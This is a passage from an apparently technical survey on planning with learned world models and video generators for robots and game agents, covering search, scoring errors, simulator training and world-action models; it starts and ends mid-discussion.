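The fivefold improvement may not carry over to other policies, because this one had only ten demonstrations per task, whereas the world model had also trained on about five hours of unstructured robot movement. In a simulated benchmark of two-stage tasks, π0 alone succeeded 38% of the time and the full system 60%. Planning without π0's suggestions succeeded only 22% of the time, so the search needed those suggestions to outperform π0. Good suggestions also saved time. On one of the real tasks, the planner did best with about 10 seconds of planning, compared with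 32 seconds when it started from scratch.

### What do searching and replanning each add?

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested existing world models, varying only the planner. With one model, JEPA-WM, planning once per episode on Push-T succeeded in 12.5% of 144 episodes with a search of 5 rounds of 64 candidates, and in 67.4% with 30 rounds of 300. Replanning during the episode raised the smaller search's success rate to 36.1% but added less than one percentage point to the larger search's. In a maze task, replanning raised success from 77.1% to 91.0% even with a large search.

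After a large search in the maze, the top-scored candidate did no better than one drawn at random from the last round (75.7% and 76.9%). The scores had still helped by guiding the search for 30 rounds, which left candidates that were nearly all alike. After a small search, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 56.2% of episodes and a random one in 34.0%. But 90.3% of the small searches had found at least one candidate that would have worked, so the planner often failed to choose a good plan it had already found. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) similarly traces failures of such planners, including V-JEPA 2's, to the scoring.

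A search can replace a good plan with a bad one. *FlexiWorld* (2026) compares a planner that searches with one that produces a plan directly, on the same 1,200 Push-T cases. The search succeeded in 183 cases where the direct plan failed and failed in 69 where the direct plan succeeded, a net gain of 9.5 percentage points for the search.

*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) states that adding a reasonably accurate world model to a policy never makes it worse. This may be true on average, but the 69 lost cases show how much the claim depends on the model being "reasonably accurate". A planner gives up a good plan whenever its model predicts a better result for a bad one, and a wider search gives it more chances to do so.

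### Choosing among a policy's own proposals

A policy that already acts sensibly can supply all the candidate actions for a search. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford, describes a robot policy made from a video generator without changing the network's design. The researchers encoded the robot's actions and a value as extra frames of the video. The value estimates how well the task will go from the predicted state. The model can therefore output an action sequence, a picture of the expected result and a value for that result. Without planning, it succeeded in 98.5% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and in 67.1% on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks.

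To plan, the program draws several action sequences from the policy. For each one, it predicts the resulting state three times and the value of each predicted state five times, then combines the 15 values. It picks the sequence with the highest combined value without refining any of them, and the robot carries out all two seconds of that sequence before the program chooses again. Each choice takes about five seconds.

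At first the predictions were too optimistic, because the model had learned almost entirely from successful demonstrations. For example, it could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the slider on a resealable bag. So the researchers trained a second copy of the model on 648 recorded attempts and used that copy to make the predictions.

They then tested two difficult tasks on a two-armed robot, collecting scattered candies in a bowl and putting a candy into a resealable bag. Planning raised the average score, which measures how much of the task the robot completed, by 12.5 points. The extra recordings may account for some of this, since the policy that proposed the actions hadn't trained on them. But another version, which used the same recordings to estimate each action's value directly without predicting its result, scored lower, which suggests that the predictions helped.

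The gain is much smaller in the simulated kitchens. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), Cosmos Policy succeeded 66.8% of the time when it chose among four proposals by value and 65.9% of the time with a single proposal. The difference is too small to rule out chance.

To measure how much a better choice could help, Yuan and colleagues returned the simulated robot to 48 recorded moments and tried 16 proposals from each. A random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time. Choosing a successful proposal whenever one existed would have raised this to 79.2%. At 42 of the 48 moments, the choice made no difference because the 16 proposals either all succeeded or all failed. The researchers also used the model's original value estimates without further training, which may have made good proposals harder to recognize.

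These results are reasonably consistent. Search helps little when a policy nearly always succeeds or when all its proposals fail in the same way. It can help a great deal when the policy is unreliable but some of its proposals, or small changes to them, would work.

### Practising inside the simulator

Five seconds is a long time if an object is already slipping out of the gripper. A policy that has practised in a simulator beforehand can react much faster. The idea goes back at least to Dyna, a design that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1991, and which *Cosmos Policy* lists among the influential works that combine planning with learning. A Dyna agent acts in the real environment, learns a model from the results, and between real actions practises on transitions that the model generates. In its best-known version, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that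 will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each transition to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The correction is the same whether the cart really moved from 0 to 5 or the model only predicted it would. If the model is accurate, thousands of simulated moves can replace real ones.

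Dreamer, a series of agents, uses neural networks to combine a simulator with control. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human recordings. It learned from up to 100 million steps in the game itself, which would probably be impractical for a physical robot.

Dreamer 4 learned without any live play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The world model first learned to predict what follows from an action. Next, the researchers added a policy, which learned to imitate the players, and a network that predicts rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. Leaving out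 some averaging, the program calculates the return from each moment of an imagined sequence of $T$ steps as

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma R_{t+1},\qquad R_T=v_T$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward and $v_T$ is an estimate of the rewards still to come when the sequence ends. If $R_t$ turns out higher than the agent's own estimate for that moment, $v_t$, training makes the action it took more likely. If it is lower, training makes the action less likely. An additional term keeps the policy from straying too far from what the human players did.

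With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.997$, a reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so the reward for finding one would count for almost nothing at the start. Hafner and colleagues instead defined 20 smaller tasks with their own rewards. Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out these tasks, and a fixed list of prompts guided it through the necessary ones in an order that people had chosen.

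The researchers also took care to keep the agent's task from influencing the simulator. The policy can use the world model's internal features, but the world model receives no information about the task, so its predictions depend on the agent's actions, not its goal. They trained the world model on a uniform sample of the recordings because training it on the successful excerpts that the policy imitated might have given it the same bias towards success that Chen and colleagues found in robot simulators.

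Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It found diamonds in 0.7% of them and made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before a diamond, in 29%. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning from recordings alone. A policy built on Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model, learned to imitate the same recordings and made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4 also did better after practicing in the world model than it did with imitation alone, especially on the later and more difficult items.

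Similar training can work for physical robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), feedback from a world model raised a policy's average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. But the quality of the simulator matters a great deal, because a policy can also learn the wrong behavior from the simulator's mistakes. This happened when Chen and colleagues trained a policy to turn a QR code.

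In Google DeepMind's experiments with SIMA and Genie 3, SIMA pursued goals in generated worlds and could in principle have learned from the results. Training an agent in a simulator also requires a program that scores what the agent did and adjusts its network accordingly. Hafner and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that models such as Genie 3 were less useful for training agents because they still struggled with the precise physics of object interactions. Such models also often needed many processors to run a single scene. Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so it couldn't have stood in for *Minecraft*. These remarks predate Genie 4.

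### Does the finished policy still plan?

When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, its policy takes as input features the network has computed from the frames so far, and outputs an action. It doesn't need to generate future frames or compare alternatives. Researchers sometimes call the policy's practice before play "background planning", but that term doesn't settle whether the policy itself plans.

The definition of a planner concerns how a system makes its current choice, so Dreamer 4's training alone does not make it a planner. During training, it learned to favor actions whose predicted consequences brought more reward. In that sense it selects actions because of their predicted consequences, but those predictions were about imagined situations in the past.

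A planner and a policy trained in simulation respond differently when circumstances change. If the target is 10, the policy may have learned to move the cart by 5 when it stands at 0. When the target changes to 6, a planner given the new objective can immediately choose a different move, but the policy will still move the cart by 5 until it has had more training. A policy that takes the target as an input, as Dreamer 4 does with its tasks, may handle a new target well. But if the cart's weight doubles, the planner needs only a corrected simulator, while the policy needs more training unless it has already learned how to adapt.

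The policy might instead predict consequences internally, which is harder to rule out. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which can produce rollouts, from implicit ones, whose predictive knowledge exists only in a network's learned features. Dreamer 4's policy has access to such knowledge because it uses features from a network that learned to predict the game. These features were useful, since a policy that learned by imitation did better with them than with Gemma 3's features.

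Representing what tends to happen next differs from comparing what would follow from different actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledged, in discussing their theorem, that a policy can encode a world model without using it to choose actions. Better evidence that a policy compares actions would be features that represent the results of several possible actions, and an experiment in which altering one of those predicted results changes the action taken. Without such evidence, Dreamer 4's policy is better described as a reflex trained by planning.

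*V-JEPA 2* suggests training a policy inside the world model and using the policy's output as the starting point for the planner's search, much as Liu and colleagues later did with a policy trained on demonstrations. The policy would still respond by reflex, but the search would make the robot's movement depend on the simulator's predictions again.

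## Does a more realistic simulator lead to better decisions?

An error in a simulator's predictions matters to a planner only if it changes which action the planner chooses. Showing the wrong wallpaper in a generated video may not change which grasp a robot chooses, but a mistake about whether the gripper is holding the cup can, even if the video looks flawless. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, tested whether planners make better choices when the videos are better.

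### Sharp videos and bad pushes

Their tasks are small and physical. A ball has to reach a goal line while a gust of wind, different in each scene, blows it sideways. A simulated arm pushes a block onto a target or, in an easier version, reaches for a point. In Language-Table, a robot pushes a block across a table towards a target, both in simulation and in real recordings. For each candidate action, a video generator produces a rollout from the opening scene, and the planner scores it. The planner then commits to one action for the whole clip. The main generator has only 28 million weights, so the researchers could retrain it many times.

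They also varied the support, meaning how well the training data cover the actions a planner considers. Most training clips show a default action. Clips showing any other action made up 25% of the data (high support), 5% (partial) or 0.5% (low).

The measure of success is regret, which is how much worse the chosen action does than the best one available. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the true expected value of action $a$ in scene $x$, $a^*$ is the best action and $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the planner's probability of choosing $a$, then

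$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mu(x,a^*)-\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big]$$

The researchers scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. It can't exceed a limit that depends on the model and the data:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)\le \varepsilon\,\lVert\alpha_{\pi^*}-\alpha_\pi\rVert+\mathbb{E}\big[\hat u(x,a^*)-\hat u_\pi(x)\big],\qquad \alpha_\pi(x,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x)}$$

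$\varepsilon$ is the model's typical error in predicting an action's value, after subtracting any error that all the actions share. The weight $\alpha_\pi$ compares how often the planner takes an action with how often the recorded people or programs ($\pi_b$) took it. $\pi^*$ is a planner that always chooses the best action. The last term is the predicted value that the planner gives up by not taking the best action. It is never positive for a planner that always takes the action with the highest predicted value.

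A good average isn't enough because the first term is a product. The size of $\alpha$ is 2 for a planner that always takes an action found in a quarter of the clips, but about 14 if the action appears in 0.5% of them. An error on such a rare action hardly affects $\varepsilon$, which is an average over the recordings.

Nobody knows the best action in advance, so Kim and colleagues turned the limit into a test that compares the planner's choice with each alternative. The choice passes if its predicted advantage exceeds the model's estimated error multiplied by the difference in support. On simulated Language-Table, 22% of decisions passed. Those decisions had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

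The researchers then selected the same share of decisions, 22%, by how closely the videos matched a reference pixel by pixel. The decisions with the most accurate pixels had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others. These figures combine decisions from many trained models, so they don't show that accurate pictures cause bad decisions. Within any one model, pixel accuracy had almost no correlation with regret (−0.03), whereas the correlation for the test was −0.40. Pixel accuracy is probably uninformative because it counts every pixel equally, and a block that stops slightly short of its target changes few of them.

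Among whole models, too, the more realistic one led to worse decisions. On a standard measure of realism, where lower is better, the ordinary generator scored 22 and the researchers' improved system scored 80. But the ordinary generator's regret was 3.1 times as high.

However, the test does not detect confounding, which Kim and colleagues assume is absent from the recordings. In the example of the drivers and the hidden obstacles, 13.5% of drives include braking, so support is not a problem. The model would also perfectly predict new drives by the same drivers, so the test would approve the decision never to brake.

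### Why a wider search can choose worse

Suppose one action is worth 1 and the simulator predicts this correctly. All the other actions are worth 0, but their predictions contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The planner chooses whichever action has the highest prediction. Assuming the errors follow a normal distribution:

| Bad actions considered | Average score of the best-looking one | Chance that the planner picks a bad action |
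|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 90% |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. A wider search gives more bad actions a chance to look good by luck, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. For $N$ actions whose errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average best score is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which keeps growing slowly with $N$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking of 100 bad actions would score only about 0.25, and the search would be safe. An error that raised every prediction by the same amount would do no harm.

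In this example the good action was on the list from the start. When it isn't, a wider search may be the only way to find it, so the effect of searching more depends on the quality of the predictions. Kim and colleagues found that with partial support, raising the number of candidates from 16 to 128 cut the ordinary model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30, but with low support, regret rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaging several rollouts for each action didn't help in the low-support case either, because averaging removes random variation between rollouts but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

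*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how the problem develops during a single search. A simulated robot crosses a maze using a world model that predicts abstract descriptions instead of pixels. The planner repeatedly adjusts each plan to reduce the predicted distance to a subgoal, measured on the model's internal scale. At 720 moments, the researchers also carried out the plans to measure the real distance. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 adjustments but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

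The same model ranked plans reasonably well when they hadn't come from the search. From eight recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the eight plans had each won a long search, it picked the best one 12% of the time. The search had favoured plans that the model overrated, so a high score was no longer much evidence of a good plan.

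Poor predictions can make a planner fail even when its objective is sound. *Search or Scoring?* tests a planner's objective on real and predicted final images from Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The objective separated successes from failures almost perfectly on real images (0.94, where 0.5 is chance), but scored only 0.54 on predicted ones. Averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

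A bad plan can also come from a poor search. In the same study, a planner failed 20 of 64 Push-T tasks, and in 17 of these failures the model scored a known solution above every candidate recorded from the search. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changed only the search and reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. The original planner drew five unrelated small movements for each step of the model, and these largely cancelled out, while the new one held a single movement for the whole step. At least 74 of the original 135 failures, or about 55%, were therefore avoidable with the same models.

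### Small errors over many steps

Rollouts of several steps have a further weakness, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose every step adds an error $\delta$ and multiplies the error already present by $L$. After $n$ steps, the total is

$$e_n=\delta\,(1+L+\dots+L^{n-1})=\delta\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}\qquad (L\neq 1)$$

If $\delta$ is one millimetre, the error after 20 steps is about 5 millimetres when $L$ is 0.8 and about 187 millimetres when $L$ is 1.2. When $L$ is 1, the errors add up to 20 millimetres. A block sliding into a corner resembles the case where $L$ is below 1, since the corner stops it in the same place even if its path was slightly off. A ball bouncing between round posts resembles the case where $L$ is above 1, because each bounce magnifies a small difference in direction.

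Replanning from real observations limits the damage from prediction errors. The predictions then only need to be accurate enough to choose a good next move, though for some tasks even that requires looking far ahead. A video that looks good for two seconds is little evidence that a thirty-second rollout will be accurate. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) therefore favours closed-loop tests, which measure whether an agent acting on the predictions completes its task.

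### Video models in a closed loop

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, ran such tests with a range of image and video generators. In each case, a policy proposed several plans, and the agent used the generator's predictions to choose among them. With a vision-language model as the policy, the main results were:

| Task | Without a world model | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
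| Recognize a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Handle objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Success on the recognition task correlated with controllability, or how closely the predicted view matched the true view after the same movement. The models whose pictures were rated most attractive by networks trained to match human preferences were not reliably the most useful. Controllability is also a kind of realism, but it requires showing the right result of a particular action, which an attractive picture may not do.

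Additional training on recordings with actions raised the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 from 58.3% to 62.6% on recognition. With such training, SVD, a generator about a tenth of that size, reached 61.0%, higher than Wan2.1 scored before the training. Yet the top recognition score came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that received only text prompts and no additional training, so a strong general model can sometimes make up for coarse control.

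The recognition results also overstate how much the generated views help planning, because the agent used them to help identify the object as well as to decide where to go. On the robot arm, where planning depends on predicting contact, the gain was two percentage points, or four trials out of 200. A weaker policy benefited much more, improving from 24.0% to 44.7% with SVD.

*WorldArena* (2026) found a similar division among newer models. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but improved little on robot-specific measures.

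### Agents that have an exact simulator

Even perfect predictions help an agent only if it uses them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models on four kinds of task, including box-pushing puzzles and moving objects with a robot arm. They gave each model a copy of the environment to use as a simulator, so its predictions couldn't be wrong. At each turn, the agent could try an action in the copy or carry it out for real.

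Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in almost every task, and its success rate dropped from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered the average further.

The agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. They also tended to test one idea and look for confirmation when they could have compared several. Tasks with more simulator calls had lower success rates, though this may be partly because agents made more calls on hard tasks. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, each simulation also uses one of a limited number of turns, which could account for some of the losses. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

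A conventional search program always uses its simulator's predictions, because its code compares the predicted results and takes the best. An agent that can choose when to use a simulator has to learn when to run it, what to compare and when to stop. Until it does, having a simulator may not improve its choices.

### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to OpenAI's plans for Sora within days of its announcement in February 2024. Landymore reports in *Sora Not Sorry* that LeCun called modelling the world for action by generating pixels "as wasteful and doomed to failure" as analysis by synthesis, a largely abandoned way of interpreting an image by trying to generate a matching one.

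The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* summarizes why LeCun expected failure. Text consists of a finite set of symbols, so a language model can express its uncertainty by giving each possible next word a probability. The possible next frames of a video form a continuous range with an enormous number of dimensions, and LeCun considered this uncertainty too hard for generative models to handle. The charge of waste has a different basis. A model that has to reproduce pixels uses capacity on texture and lighting, which may be irrelevant to choosing an action, as *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* explains. LeCun's alternative is the approach behind V-JEPA, which can ignore unpredictable details.

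The prediction of failure has not held up well. Diffusion models handle the uncertainty by sampling one possible future at a time, and they now produce long, convincing videos. Robots were also already planning with predicted pixels in 2016. The charge of waste has more support, since planning with V-JEPA 2 was far faster than planning with NVIDIA's Cosmos. Some theory also supports LeCun. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a link between a JEPA model's training error and its planning regret. In the paper's experiments, abstract prediction worked better than input-level prediction when observations were unpredictable.

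LeCun thinks agents need to predict the results of their actions. In an April 2026 talk, he complained that almost none of today's AI agents can do this (Brown University, 2026).

One difficulty for this approach is that how easily something can be predicted doesn't show how much it matters. The hands of a wall clock are easy to predict but irrelevant to a robot clearing the table, while the direction a dropped screw will roll is hard to predict and may matter a great deal. For a model to keep only what matters, its training has to take account of the objective.

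### Models accurate only in what affects the choice

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model. One network turns the board or screen into a hidden state. A second takes the hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third estimates, from a hidden state, which moves are promising and how well the game will go. Training follows recorded play for five moves at a time and corrects only the predicted rewards, moves and values, so the hidden state doesn't need to contain enough information to redraw the board.

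MuZero's model was built without the rules of Go, chess or shogi, yet MuZero matched AlphaZero, a superhuman predecessor that used them. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, its search worked as well as a search with the true rules, even with about 100 times as much search time per move as in training. In Atari, more search soon stopped helping, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

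Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, a model implies an estimate of how good it is to be in state $s$:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

The average is over the actions $a$ that the policy might take and the next states $s'$ that the model predicts, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

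For someone who wants the cup to stay whole, a model that gives the right chances of breakage, 0.9 for a push to the left and 0.1 for a push to the right, is equivalent to the truth, even if it puts the shards in the wrong places. A photorealistic model that gives 0.3 and 0.5 would favour the push to the left, which is more likely to break the cup. Grimm and colleagues also proved that the usual way of training a model, making the recorded data as probable as possible, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the permitted models include one. For example, a model with limited capacity may use that capacity to predict where the shards land rather than whether the cup breaks.

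A model can leave out details only when it serves few purposes. If the same person also needs space for a laptop, the model has to predict where the cup stops. As the model has to work for more policies and value functions, fewer models qualify, until only the true model is left.

Training a model to predict value does not guarantee value equivalence either. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's predictions with real results in three simple games. The errors grew steadily with the number of steps, even for the policy that had gathered the training data, and were larger for action sequences that this policy rarely took. The researchers then removed the learned move probabilities that guide MuZero's search, and estimated values by random play inside the model. Planning failed completely in two of the three games. The move probabilities normally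 keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Poor support in the training data is therefore a problem even for models that don't predict pixels.

### The case for planning with video generators

Researchers who plan with video generators can cite Grimm and colleagues' theorem in their own favor, because the more varied the requests, the less a model can safely leave out. A household robot will get requests that nobody anticipated when its model was trained. If someone asks it to turn the cup so that the handle faces the window, a model that learned only the chance of breakage is useless, while a video at least shows the handle. Video generators can also learn from ordinary footage, which contains no rewards, whereas MuZero's training requires them. Generators such as Sora reduce the waste by working on compressed latents, although the latents must still contain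 enough detail to redraw the picture.

In World-in-World, adding a video generator usually improved the policy, and letting SVD simulate an average of 11 futures per task instead of 3 raised success on recognition from 53.4% to 61.0%. *ProWorld* (2026) compares predicted and real success rates for 12 combinations of robot policy and task, and reports a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the smaller Cosmos 3 model. Much of the remaining error came from predictions that were too high. According to the fitted line, a policy that never succeeds in reality would have a predicted success rate of about 18%. Training on recordings of failures reduced this to about 11%. As in the earlier tests of robot policies, though, predictions that are accurate on average can still be wrong about individual choices.

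Kim and colleagues may themselves provide the best reply, since they improved their planner's decisions while keeping a video generator. When support was low, adding 300 clips of the missing actions cut regret on simulated Language-Table from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips from the original source cut it only to 0.38. Their test also worked on CogVideoX-2B, a much larger generator that other researchers had trained. Decisions that passed the test had a regret of 0.016, compared with 0.245 for the others.

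## Is generating a video of success already planning?

Most of the planners described so far propose possible actions and use a model to predict the result of each. With goal-conditioned generation, a program can instead generate a video in which the cup ends up in the bowl, work out which movements would produce that video, and have the robot make them. No program compares alternatives, so if this method works well, it seriously challenges the view that a simulator becomes a planner only when engineers add search.

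### Reading actions off a video

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented an early system of this kind, called UniPi, in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*. It starts with a camera image and an instruction, such as to put a red block to the right of a cyan one. A video generator first produces a few widely spaced frames of a robot carrying out the instruction, then fills in the frames between them. An inverse dynamics model infers the action that leads from each frame to the next, and the robot then performs those actions.

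The two models learn separately. The generator needs videos with captions but no record of actions. The inverse dynamics model needs recorded actions, but these can come from a smaller set of poor attempts, because the model only has to learn which movement produces which change in the picture.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to paint a block by putting it in the right bowl and then place it as instructed. The generator had trained on 200,000 videos of a scripted program doing such tasks. When instructions combined words in ways that were not in the training data, UniPi succeeded 60.1% of the time if the instruction named a place and 46.1% if it named a position relative to another block. A diffusion model that generated the robot's actions directly, without images, succeeded 12.5% and 9.6% of the time.

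Du and colleagues call the generator a planner. In their experiments, it made one video at the start, and the robot carried out the whole sequence without checking the result. They also report a 77.1% success rate on real robot data, but this is the share of generated videos whose last frame a classifier judged to show success, which can be measured without moving a robot.

### Diffuser

A year earlier, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, had gone further in merging the model with the planner. Their system, Diffuser, generates no pictures. It generates a table of numbers with one column per moment, and each column holds a state and an action:

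$$\tau=\begin{bmatrix}s_0&s_1&\dots&s_T\\a_0&a_1&\dots&a_T\end{bmatrix}$$

Diffuser starts from random noise and removes the noise from all columns of the table together, much as Sora does with the frames of a clip. Early columns can therefore depend on later ones, which suits planning because what to do now depends on the goal.

A user can set the objective in either of two ways. To reach a particular place, the program keeps overwriting the first column's state with the present state and the last column's with the goal, and the model fills in the rest. To earn a reward, the program uses a second network that predicts the total reward $J$ of a plan. At each denoising step it pushes the plan a little in the direction that raises $J$:

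$$\tau^{i-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+\alpha\Sigma\nabla J(\mu),\;\Sigma\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's estimate of the slightly cleaner plan, $\Sigma$ is the amount of randomness in the step, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Diffuser did very well in mazes where the only reward is at the goal. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, it scored 123.0 in the largest maze, while MPPI, a conventional search method that had the maze's true dynamics, scored 5.1. Diffuser did just as well, without further training, when the goal moved to a random place in each episode. It was trained on recordings of a controller travelling between random points, so it often had to find a route that wasn't in them. In one illustration, a model trained only on straight paths joined two of them into a V.

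Diffuser was excellent at generating plans, but when Janner and colleagues also tried using it as an ordinary simulator inside a search method such as MPPI, it did no better than acting at random.

With a reward network attached, Diffuser fits the definition of a planner, because the predicted reward of a plan changes which actions the plan contains. It does this without listing candidates and picking one. The reward network's repeated pushes happen inside the process that generates the plan, so even if they count as a kind of search, no separate part of Diffuser could be labeled "the simulator". Searching over several plans can still help. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a later system for walking robots that steers generation by reward in the same way, but adds a final step that generates several plans and keeps the one with the highest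 score.

### World-action models

In 2026, several groups built robots on the same idea as UniPi but with far larger video generators. A world-action model produces future frames and the robot actions that go with them. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe NVIDIA's DreamZero, which they made from the 14-billion-weight video generator Wan2.1. They write what it learns as a product:

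$$p(o_{\text{future}},a\mid o_{\text{past}},c)=p(o_{\text{future}}\mid o_{\text{past}},c)\;\,p(a\mid o_{\text{past}},o_{\text{future}})$$

where $c$ is the instruction. The first factor is a video generator and the second is an inverse dynamics model, so this is UniPi's design in a single network. Unlike UniPi, DreamZero works in a closed loop. It generates 1.6 seconds of video and action at a time, and real camera frames then replace the generated ones in its memory. After much optimization, it can do this about seven times a second.

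The training data for one robot, the two-armed AgiBot G1, consisted of about 500 hours of people operating it in homes, shops and offices. The researchers tested DreamZero in new places with new objects and compared it with vision-language-action models, which don't predict any video. "Progress" in this table is the average share of a task that the robot completed:

| Test | DreamZero | Best of the other models |
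|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, kinds of task in the training data (progress) | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new kinds of task (progress) | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new kinds of task (progress) | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, new kinds of task (complete success) | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The new tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. Most failures began with errors in the generated video, which the robot then reproduced.

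*From Video to Action* (2026), by the robotics company 1X, describes two separate models for its humanoid robot NEO. The first is a video generator with 14 billion parameters, trained on 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of robot data. It takes 11 seconds to produce five seconds of video, and an inverse dynamics model then takes another second to extract the movements. NEO tried each task 30 times. It had some success at ironing a shirt and scrubbing a dish, but never managed to draw a smiley face or pour cereal.

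1X also tried generating eight videos of NEO pulling a tissue from a box and having the robot carry out the best one. This raised the success rate from 30% to 45%. A quick look was enough to reject some of the videos, such as those in which NEO picked up the whole box.

A world-action model has since taken second place in an open competition, the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026).

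### Does the robot need the video?

If the generated video is the plan, a robot should do much worse without it. *Fast-WAM* (2026) tests this with a model that learns to predict video during training but skips the prediction when it acts. The model remained competitive with versions that generate video of the future before acting. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. On this evidence, predicting video mainly helps the model learn about the world, and the robot acts without planning ahead.

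Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, found that this holds only for familiar tasks. They compared two models that differed only in whether the part that produces actions could use the part that represents the future. On the simulated tasks they had trained on, the models succeeded 97.8% and 96.9% of the time. When the researchers changed conditions such as the camera angle and lighting, the model that could use its representation of the future succeeded 67.7% of the time and the other 53.8%. The gap was largest on tasks for which the models had seen videos but no recorded actions, at 69.9% against 5.9%.

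Yet even then, the robot didn't need a finished video. Zhou and colleagues ran the video part for a single denoising step, when the predicted video was still pure noise, and kept almost all of the benefit. On one set of tasks, the nine remaining steps changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. DreamZero shows a similar pattern when it is trained for it. Cutting its denoising from four steps to one reduced progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%, but a version trained on noisy video reached 74%. The features that guide the robot seem to be ready well before the video shows anything recognizable, so the robot isn't copying a finished video.

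### Planning as inference

The idea behind all these systems is older than video generators. One assumes that the goal was reached and infers what probably happened, instead of asking which action is best. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces this idea to work by Todorov in 2006, which showed that probabilistic inference can solve certain control problems.

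Let $\tau$ be a possible future, including the actions in it, and let $G$ mean that the future ends in success. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\tau\mid G)=\frac{p(\tau)\,p(G\mid\tau)}{p(G)}$$

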